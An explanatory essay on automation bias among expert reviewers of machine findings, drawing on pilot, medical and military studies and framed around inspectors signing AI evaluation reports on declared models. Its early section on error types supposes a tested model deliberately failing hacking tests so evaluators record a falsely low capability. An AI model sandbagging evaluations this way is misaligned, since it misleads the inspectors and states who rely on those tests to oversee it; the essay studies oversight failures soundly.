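# Automation bias when experts review machine-generated findings

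## What reviewers of machine findings get wrong, and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency of people who review a machine's output to accept it when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Research on it began with pilots and cockpit computers, then spread to hospitals, where software suggests diagnoses and warns of dangerous prescriptions. It now includes studies of people who work with language models. The bias matters most where an institution relies on human reviewers to catch machine errors before they sign off.

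The inspection of AI models could become such a place. Suppose several states have agreed to report their most capable models, called declared models, to an international inspectorate. An inspector is reviewing an AI-written report on one of these models. Evaluation agents (AI systems that run tests on another AI model and report the results) spent a week testing it, and an AI judge (a language model that scores another model's answers or actions) did the marking. The report contains a page of scores and forty flagged transcripts, which are full records of what the tested model received, said and did. It ends with a proposed conclusion that the model can do what its owners declared and nothing more dangerous, followed by a space for the inspector's signature.

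### The errors, by name

The machine can make two kinds of error before a reviewer sees its findings. A false flag reports a problem that doesn't exist, for example by labeling a transcript "helped with a nerve agent" when the model refused. A missed case is a real problem that the machine did not report. For example, the model may have failed the hacking tests on purpose, and the agents accepted the low score as a true measure of its ability.

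The inspector's own mistakes have separate names. A commission error is approving or acting on a wrong finding, as when the inspector upholds the nerve-agent flag and accuses the state of a breach. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, the inspector opens only the forty flagged transcripts and misses the hacking tests, which were not flagged. Signing a wrong all-clear combines the two, since the inspector approves a false statement and overlooks a problem.

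Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, so that the machine's errors go uncaught. For example, an inspector might find a proposed conclusion plausible and sign it without opening a transcript. This usually does no harm, because the conclusion is right. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

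Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than its reliability warrants. For example, after thirty clean reports, an inspector who is also handling two other files might stop sampling the unflagged transcripts. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to divided attention and treats it as overlapping with automation bias.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice that is right or better than their own judgement. For example, an inspector who caught the agents in one silly false flag last month might strike out a correct flag today. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting each output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Here the inspector would uphold the 37 good flags and strike out the three false ones. This definition is common, though *In Search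 of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has not defined the term well. It is also a demanding standard, since a reviewer fully meets it only by being right every time.

### Three measures, one reviewer

Researchers measure these errors in three main ways, which can give very different results for the same person. Suppose, in another invented example, that the evaluation agents produce 100 findings, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the inspector rules on each.

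| | Machine right (80) | Machine wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector accepts | 76 | 9 |
| Inspector rejects | 4 | 11 |

The simplest measure is over-acceptance, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. Here it is 9 out of 20, or 45%. Over-rejection, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. The inspector judges 87 of the 100 findings correctly, compared with the machine's 80, but still accepts almost half of the machine's errors. More than one in ten of the 85 findings the inspector accepts are wrong.

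Another measure is how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. It requires a blind review, in which the inspector judges each case before, or without, seeing the machine's verdict. Suppose the inspector, working blind, was right on 15 of the 20 cases where the machine erred and wrong on the other five. Of the nine accepted errors, the inspector would have made five anyway, and the machine's verdict changed a correct judgement in the other four. The rate is therefore four out of 15, or 27%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term "over-reliance" only for this switch from a correct judgement to wrong advice.

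The third measure compares accuracy on the wrong-output cases with the unaided baseline, which is the accuracy of the same kind of reviewer on the same cases without the machine. If unaided reviewers err on 5 of those 20 cases, they get 75% right, against 55% for the inspector who saw the machine's verdicts. The machine therefore accounts for only 20 of the 45 points of over-acceptance, and the other 25 reflect how hard the cases are. If unaided reviewers had erred on 9 of the 20, the over-acceptance rate would still be 45%, but the machine would have done no net harm on these cases.

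A table of findings also leaves out missed cases, because they produce no finding to accept or reject. To count omission errors, someone has to know about problems that the machine failed to report. One way is to slip planted errors, which are cases with a known answer, into the work and measure how many a reviewer catches.

### Bias or difficulty

A recent hospital trial shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight board-certified pathologists read 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI system's prediction on display and once without. Accuracy was 83.2% without the prediction and 91.7% with it. The prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 aided readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the error in 93 of those 120 (77.5%). Taken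 alone, that percentage makes it look as if pathologists have stopped checking the AI's predictions.

In 81 of those 93 readings, however, the same pathologist also got the case wrong without the AI. Only 12 went from right to wrong, which is 0.2% of all aided readings and 10% of the 120 with a wrong prediction. Pathologists who were right alone met a wrong prediction in at most 39 readings, so the 12 are at least 31% of those. On the 120 readings, accuracy was at most 11 points lower with the AI than without it. These figures are uncertain because eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 readings cover just 15 distinct cases. A pathologist who reads the same slide twice will also sometimes change the diagnosis with no machine involved.

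Researchers disagree on how to classify those 81 readings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and set out the eight possible combinations of first judgement, advice and final decision. The older scheme counts reviewers as over-relying if their first judgement was wrong, the advice was wrong and they stayed wrong. A scheme from 2023 leaves this case out because nothing shows that the advice influenced the decision. Ten of the experiments follow the older scheme and ten the newer, so their headline rates measure different things. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, which limits what they show about experts.

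Medical studies have found fairly low rates on the second measure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct first assessment at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% they cite from earlier work in other medical specialties.

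None of this sorting is possible without an unaided group. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments in the field, in which 2,784 US crowd workers checked suggested greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The suggestions were labelled as AI-generated, but the researchers had written them by hand to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of the misspelt numbers, about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot.

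The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining 69% is due to automation bias, because every participant saw a suggestion and nobody knows how many would have got those tables wrong without one. One item points strongly to difficulty. For a table from the company BlackBerry, the suggested figure was correct, but seeing this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants ruled correctly. Most rejected the figure, although simply deferring to the machine would have given them the right answer.

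Studies with a baseline have mixed results. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, included a control condition without decision support. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in the control condition. Correct support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. This is good evidence of automation bias, including omission errors, because the comparison controls for the difficulty of the prescriptions.

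*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides weaker evidence of automation bias. On 122 questions where confidence was low, people who saw an AI's two candidate answers gained 17.4 points over the unaided baseline when the AI was right, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The paper treats this asymmetry as over-reliance, but on the questions the AI got wrong, its answers failed to help people rather than making them do worse than the baseline.

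*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, pooling ten datasets with about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people, from dermatologists to crowd workers. Its estimates imply that people with AI advice scored about five points below unaided people when the AI was wrong, and about five and a half above them when it was right, which was 77% of the time. People kept a correct first choice in 80% of cases where wrong advice contradicted it, but adopted correct advice in only 34% of cases where it contradicted a wrong first choice. In these datasets, algorithm aversion is at least as large a problem as automation bias.

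### Leaning towards yes, and telling right from wrong

An acceptance rate mixes two further things, and Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, to pull them apart. Let H be the share of right outputs that a reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong outputs accepted, and let z turn a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

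The quantity d′ measures discrimination, which is how well a reviewer tells right output from wrong. The quantity c measures the reviewer's general lean, and is negative if they tend to accept output and positive if they tend to reject it.

For the invented inspector, H is 0.95 and F is 0.45, which gives a d′ of about 1.77 and a c of about −0.76. This lean towards accepting findings is close to ideal, although it looks like the problem. If four findings in five are right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best c for someone with this d′ is about −0.78.

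An inspectorate might well consider passing a wrong finding four times as bad as rejecting a right one, in which case the best c is zero. The inspector would then pass about four of the 20 wrong findings instead of nine, and reject about 15 right findings instead of four. Over-acceptance would fall by more than half, although the inspector would be no better at telling right findings from wrong ones.

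In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and in 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations also did not measurably change how well participants told right advice from wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make the same separation in terms of lost score. They compute the best score a rational person could reach by choosing between their own answer and the AI's on every case, and the best score such a person could reach while following the AI as often as the real participants did. The difference between these two scores is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The difference between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from following it on the wrong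 cases. They reanalysed an online experiment with law-school admission questions and found that participants did follow the AI more than was ideal, as the original researchers had reported, but that this lowered their scores only slightly. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust it less would not have addressed the main problem.

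### The official summary of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to an agreed statement on automation bias. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries. It treats automation bias as an established pattern in some contexts. For omission and commission errors, it cites older work in aviation and system monitoring, and it also cites newer work on AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Evidence from tasks people do with generative AI "has accumulated" since the January 2025 edition. The size and persistence of the effect appear to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. The report's list of possible remedies includes greater accountability and "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its own staff for over-reliance.

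The summary by Bengio and colleagues is fair, but its lead example, the greenhouse-gas experiment, is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions if a correction meant extra work, or if they held favourable views of AI. Both results are in the data, but the extra work also made people reject fewer right suggestions, and overall accuracy did not fall. The link with attitudes is a correlation, and the researchers had survey answers from fewer than half of the participants. The experiment also used crowd workers and had no unaided group, so it cannot show how large automation bias is in trained inspectors.

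There are three views on how experts review machine findings. The first is that they stop checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The second is that trained experts trust a machine about as much as they should. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lends this some support, because it found much weaker evidence of bias when specialists did tasks from their own work. The third is that workload, accountability and verification effort (the time and work needed to find out whether a machine finding is right) matter more than who the reviewer is.

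## The view that experts stop checking: evidence from pilots

Four psychologists did much to establish the view that experts stop checking. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran the best-known cockpit experiments. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed a theory from such results in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They trace automation bias to the way people ration attention. Checking takes effort, and when a machine is nearly always right, that effort seems wasted, so people turn their attention elsewhere. Skill doesn't prevent this, because a pilot who can read an engine gauge perfectly still has to look at it. Experience may even make the bias worse, since a veteran pilot has spent thousands of hours with automation that worked.

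Pilots are a good test of whether experts stop checking machines. They know their instruments, learn to compare them with one another, and are at risk themselves if something goes wrong. If pilots still let a machine's errors through, inspectors reading test reports at a desk probably sometimes do too.

### Two engine shutdowns

In the earliest of these studies, *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared how crews in a simulator handled an engine shutdown with a paper checklist and with two electronic ones. They also compared working from the checklist with working from memory. They concluded that crews gather less information if they perform the steps from memory, or if they read the state of the aircraft off the checklist instead of off the aircraft's own systems.

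Later writers usually cite only two percentages from the study. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its wrong advice and shut down the engine that was not on fire, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages for shutting down "an engine" and attributes them to an unnamed study. Mosier, Palmer and Degani put no percentages in their abstract, and neither later account gives the number of crews. It seems safe to conclude that pilots made this error more often with the automated checklist, but the threefold difference could be based on only a few crews.

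In a 1998 experiment described in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpits", which have computer screens in place of most dials. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today, the researchers reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire besides the central alert display. During the flight, that display showed a false fire alert, and almost every pilot shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

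When pilots explained their decisions, they also remembered several other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls these phantom memories and takes them as a sign that experience can work against a pilot, because someone who knows what a fire looks like tends to see all the signs when only some are present. The memories don't show whether the pilots misread the other displays or never looked at them and filled in the scene later. Either way, they are a problem for an inspectorate that asks its staff to confirm in writing that they checked, because these pilots could have signed such a statement in good faith.

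The same experiment provides the most direct evidence that experience doesn't protect against automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite it for the finding that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This fits well with the view that experts stop checking, but the comparison comes from one small group of pilots, and those with longer service also differ in other ways, such as age.

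### Students with and without the machine

We can't compare how pilots respond to a false fire alert with and without an alert system, because a pilot without the system has no alert to follow. We can make that comparison for missed events, since Skitka measured how often students missed them without automated help in an experiment published in 1999.

In the experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that called for a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced each event and named the response. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction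 for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not possible |
| Correct responses on the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The first row is among the cleanest results on omission errors. Both groups faced the same six events, so difficulty cannot explain why one group missed 41% of them and the other 3%. In the second row, all but one student followed at least one wrong instruction from the machine despite contrary evidence in plain view, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

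Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain this well. The students estimated its reliability at about 82%, but it announced 94% of events and 94% of its instructions were correct. Despite underestimating the aid, they followed it when it contradicted gauges they knew to be perfect. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

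The last row shows, however, that students did better overall with the aid. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, and every event counted equally, the aid would stop being worth using once it failed on about one event in five. That threshold would be lower for an organisation that cares much more about the failures than about the routine cases.

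### A second crew member, a warning, a duty to answer

Airliners have two pilots, so the second might catch what the first misses. Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested this on the same task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching for events. The co-pilot also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

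The instructions varied too. Some students were told that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges, and others were told that they had to. A third group was taught about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on such aids, and about what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared beside every direction from the aid.

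Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not report and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directions. Neither the second person nor the word "Verify" made a measurable difference. The lesson about automation bias measurably reduced the number of wrong directions students followed, to an average of 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary instructions and 3.31 under the order to check everything. The lesson had no measurable effect on missed events.

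Parasuraman and Manzey are therefore right that training does not prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a short lesson cut commission errors by about a third. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, probably because a forewarned person can check a direction that appears on the screen but has no prompt to check anything when none appears. Similarly, a warning about automation bias may well lead the inspector with forty flagged transcripts to read those forty more closely but leave the unflagged ones unopened.

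The result on pairs is less solid. With 48 crews of each size, spread over six combinations of training and prompt, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from a second person, who also had arithmetic to do. Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues ran a companion experiment with professional pilots, published in 2001, and again found automation bias in two-person crews. But as Skitka points out, that experiment had no solo pilots for comparison. It shows that two pilots can both miss a machine's error, but not whether one pilot alone would have missed more.

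In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues also varied how far pilots had to answer for their performance, and found no significant effect. When they reexamined the data, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation had double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier later took this as a sign that accountability encourages more careful analysis. The evidence is weaker than that, because the researchers looked for the pattern only after the planned comparison had shown no significant effect, and conscientious pilots might both check more and describe themselves as accountable. The part that an inspectorate can control is the outside demand to answer for one's work, which is what the experiment manipulated. Later experiments have had more success with such demands, under conditions that a later section describes.

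### How uneventful experience leads to less checking

Parasuraman and Manzey built their model to explain why experts make these errors. It starts with what they call complacency potential, a person's readiness to watch a particular system less closely. This depends partly on the person, including their attitude to technology, and partly on the system, especially how reliable and consistent it has been. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the review, bias also tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis, and when it doesn't show users its level of confidence in each case.

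Whether this readiness affects behaviour depends on the situation and on how tired and motivated the pilot is. A pilot who is inclined to leave the autopilot unchecked may still watch it on a quiet flight. When there is also a radio call to answer and a route to reprogram, the pilot takes attention away from the system that seems least likely to need it.

The pilot may then look at the underlying instruments less often, or look but barely take in what they show, because the machine has already supplied an answer. This lapse is harmless when the machine is right but becomes an omission or commission error when it is wrong.

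The outcome then affects how readily the pilot checks. Skipping a check saves effort and, on nearly every flight, does no harm, so each uneventful flight makes the pilot a little more likely to skip the next one. Noticing a failure makes the pilot more likely to check, but people who check less also notice fewer failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine gets one finding in 200 wrong and that checking a finding always exposes the error. A reviewer who checks half of the findings will discover an error about once in every 400 findings. A reviewer whose checking has dropped to a tenth will discover one in every 2,000, which will feel like good evidence that the machine hardly ever errs.

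This is the strongest argument that expertise offers no protection. Experts can apply their knowledge only if they check the finding, and the feedback affects whether they check. If the argument is right, the danger should also grow with time on the job, as long as the machine performs well and nobody tells reviewers about the errors they let through.

The model's weak point is the central role it gives to trust. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to "overtrust in the proper function of an automated system". The students in Skitka's study, however, underrated their automated aid. In a later paper, Skitka and colleagues found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions, and attributed the errors to limited attention and effort instead.

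Jovchevski and colleagues try to settle the matter by dividing automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, which looks like negligence, a person follows the machine without consulting available contrary evidence. In the strong form, which looks like deference, the person has seen the evidence but follows the machine anyway. The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, because making evidence easier to reach may help someone who hasn't looked but will do little for someone who has looked and deferred. It is hard to tell the two forms apart in the classic pilot experiments, because a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine and then remembers warning lights that were never lit could have shown either one.

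### Accidents and incident reports

Outside the simulator, the evidence comes from crashes and from pilots' own accounts. Mosier cites the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they had the autopilot in a different mode, in which the setting "-33" produces a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate until it hit a mountainside several miles short of the airport. Mosier also mentions other crews who flew into the ground because they didn't notice a mismatch between their guidance mode and their other descent settings.

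The Strasbourg crash shows that a professional crew can overlook a discrepancy on their own displays until they crash, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias in particular. The autopilot did what the crew had told it to do, so there was no wrong machine finding for them to accept. The fault lay in entering one command and not noticing its effect. Mosier stresses that the two settings look very much alike, which implicates the designers as much as the pilots. The crew's intention is also a reconstruction, and the account Mosier quotes is full of phrases like "it is believed" and "appear to have".

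Hindsight causes a more general problem. Investigators know how the flight ended, so they can tell which reading mattered among the dozens the crew had in front of them, but the crew could not easily tell at the time. Nobody investigates the flights on which a crew made the same slip and caught it a minute later, or relied on the automation just as heavily and landed safely. Accident reports can therefore show that over-reliance happens and what it can lead to, but not how often it happens or whether it is more common among veterans.

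Incident reports provide broader evidence. *Automation in Aviation*, an overview by the US research organisation MITRE, highlights two extensive reviews of automation-related events, one by a human-factors team at the Federal Aviation Administration and the other by researchers under contract to NASA. The NASA review used a database of voluntary, confidential reports from flight crews and air traffic controllers, who can report only what they noticed. A survey by Hemant Bhana in AeroSafety World (2010) asked pilots at a US airline how often they failed to notice the automation's mode after a distraction. In a typical case, the runway changes late, and the pilots reprogram the flight computer without seeing that the descent mode has changed. Pilots likewise cannot count lapses they never discover, so their answers probably understate the problem.

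An analysis of incident reports by Jacobson and Mosier (2004) offers evidence against the view that experts stop checking. Pilots who described equipment problems were more likely to have checked one indicator against another before settling on a diagnosis, while pilots in traffic conflicts in good visibility tended to react on intuition. The pilots with equipment problems checked when they had reason to think the equipment was at fault, so the finding offers limited reassurance about machine errors that have no obvious signs.

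### How far the cockpit results carry

The near-unanimous engine shutdown comes from only one scenario, flown by a small number of pilots. Skitka answers that the basic pattern has turned up repeatedly in both students and professionals. That is true, but the same few researchers produced most of those results with similar tasks. Newer work has not resolved these problems. The 2026 paper by Jovchevski and colleagues reinterprets the old pilot data. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) tests how an imperfect aid's pattern of errors affects trust and dependence, but it uses a simulated drone instead of an airline cockpit.

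Simulator experiments could overstate or understate automation bias. Participants are in no danger, so they may take less care than they would in the air. But Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, far more often than an airline would tolerate. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's theory, so many failures should have made the students more watchful than people who work with a highly reliable machine.

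A fire alarm is also a peculiar kind of machine finding, because it demands action within seconds and obeying it is usually the cautious choice. Let p be the probability that the fire is real, S the cost of shutting down a healthy engine and B the cost of leaving a burning one running. Obeying the alarm is better than ignoring it whenever

p > S / (S + B).

If leaving a fire to burn is 50 times as bad as a needless shutdown (an invented ratio), the pilot should act on any alarm with more than a 2% chance of being right. By that standard, the pilots in the 1998 experiment hardly made a mistake. They could, however, have glanced at the five other indicators first, and by their own questionnaire answers they should have. But they filled in the questionnaire at leisure, while in the simulator they had to judge whether they could spare the seconds to look.

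An inspector who signs a machine's all-clear is in nearly the opposite position. The inspector has days to decide, and accepting the machine's conclusion is the risky choice, so the fire experiment is a poor guide to how often inspectors would pass a wrong all-clear. Skitka's missed events are a closer match, because the machine also reported nothing and the evidence was available to anyone who looked. However, those participants were students who were also operating a joystick, and a model based on divided attention predicts fewer misses from someone with a single task. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a 2017 review of mostly medical studies, note that reviewers with only one task still show automation bias.

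Mosier also describes a 2007 experiment, run with four colleagues, in which pilots had to diagnose a problem, sometimes from contradictory indicators. When indicators conflicted, the pilots took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When the researchers pressed them for a quick answer, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and misdiagnosed the problem more often. So experienced pilots do check, provided they have time and can see that something doesn't fit. When the aid stayed silent, Skitka's students had no such cue unless they were already looking at the gauges.

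## The view that trained experts calibrate: evidence from military and intelligence analysis

The view that trained experts calibrate holds that they rely on a machine about as much as its performance warrants. Behind it is the hope that, if a short lesson about automation bias could cut students' commission errors by about a third, years of professional training might do much more. Governments have put some faith in this view. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that nearly 60 states had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. The declaration urges them to reduce automation bias by training the people who use such systems or approve their use.

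*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) sets out the reasoning behind this view. People who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it. People who know a little rely on it too much, because they have seen what it can do but not how it fails. As they learn more, they find out where it makes errors and start to check the outputs that need it. Officers also have a strong motive to learn this, because they may have to act on a machine's advice in combat.

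### The cost of rejecting good advice

Warnings about automation bias tend to leave out the harm algorithm aversion can do. In a hypothetical example, a machine gets 95 of 100 findings right. A reviewer who accepts everything lets five errors through. A more suspicious reviewer catches all five but also rejects one in 20 of the correct findings, adding nearly five errors. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the checking achieves almost nothing.

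More generally, let r be the share of findings that are right, A the share of right findings that the reviewer rejects, and B the share of wrong findings that the reviewer accepts. Let C_A and C_B be the costs of one error of each kind. The expected cost per finding is

r × A × C_A + (1 − r) × B × C_B.

If 95% of the machine's findings are right (r = 0.95) and both kinds of error are equally harmful, raising the rate at which reviewers reject right findings (A) by one percentage point does as much harm as raising the rate at which they accept wrong ones (B) by 19. Even if accepting a wrong finding is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the ratio is still nearly five to one. An inspectorate that makes its staff suspicious of everything could therefore do more harm than good, since any flag they wrongly reject might have revealed a real breach.

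Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy ship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgement. If so, the crew would not have fired had they trusted the system.

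The Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, gives the opposite account, in which Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter jet and the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it, partly because its interface was so complex. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding emphasises earlier choices by procurement officials and contractors about how to develop the software. His explanation could fit with either of the other two, but those contradict each other on what Aegis reported. Kahn and colleagues give the case a single sentence, which isn't enough to settle the disagreement. Until someone settles it, the Vincennes is poor evidence for either algorithm aversion or automation bias.

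The US Army's Patriot missile system is a better argument for training. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of 11 Patriot launches hit allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense, a military news site. Horowitz and Kahn report three deaths and blame a mix of machine error, human error and an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that training, doctrine and procedures can build automation bias into an organisation or reduce it, though mishaps remain possible.

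Ding disagrees about Patriot too, arguing that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction because the malfunction arose from a disconnect between soldiers and software contractors during development. Ding may well be right about the malfunction, but a better-trained crew might still have caught the false finding before firing, and two shootdowns are too few to tell whether it would have.

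### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

Horowitz and Kahn tested their reasoning in 2022 on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

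In each of the ten rounds, participants gave a first answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed teammate and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, as the researchers had predicted. The researchers combined quiz answers, familiarity and practical experience into one index of AI background. In their model, the chance of switching rises from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then falls to 16% at the top.

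The top of the curve is less certain than the rest because very few participants scored that high. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, and about three-quarters of the sample scored below roughly 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1. Switching was also not always an error, since the advice was right about half the time. Someone who rarely switched might have been discerning or just stubborn.

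Another of their results bears more directly on calibration. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background were better at telling good advice from bad. The share of their switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one, rather than from right to wrong, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is a correlation, however, and like the curve it depends on a small number of people with the most AI background.

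### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched, aid "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
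| Switched, aid still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The main result, in the last row, is that cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The percentages look low because their denominators seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the rates estimated from the researchers' statistical model are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

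The cadets also paid more attention to what they were told about the aid. They switched almost twice as often for a tested aid as for one still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both. Consistent with this, cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and less inclined to think it more accurate than people.

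The absolute switching rates are doubtful because the paper's summary tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the figures in its text. The ratio between the groups is nearly the same in both, so the comparison still holds.

The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are a bigger problem. It reports aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups and concludes that people discount correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. But the count appears to include people who already agreed with the machine. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the paper counts 516. It therefore can't have counted only the rounds where the AI contradicted the first answer.

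About half of those 516 rounds had correct advice, and the paper codes 229 of that half, nearly nine in ten, as aversion. Most of the cadets in those 229 rounds had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change. Berger and colleagues' pooled data are much better evidence that aversion is common, because their figure covers only cases where correct advice contradicted a wrong first choice.

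### Training, or skill at the task

The researchers suggest that West Point's military and AI training explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

People who are guessing should take advice more readily than people who aren't. Let a be a participant's own accuracy and r the accuracy they expect from the aid. If their errors are independent, then when the two disagree, the probability that the aid is right is

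r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)],

which is above one half exactly when r is greater than a. Suppose a participant expects the aid to be right 70% of the time (an invented figure). Someone with the public's practice score should then switch, because the aid has a 68% chance of being right. Someone with the cadets' score should not, because the chance is only 41%. Both would be reasoning well, but the civilian would follow wrong advice more often and look more biased.

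Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background, and cadets still made significantly fewer errors. This supports the case for training but doesn't settle the question. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Skill can also either raise or lower the error rate, since skilled participants give more correct first answers that they could abandon after wrong advice, but have more reason to stand by them. If these effects roughly cancel out, adjusting for practice scores will change little even when skill matters a great deal.

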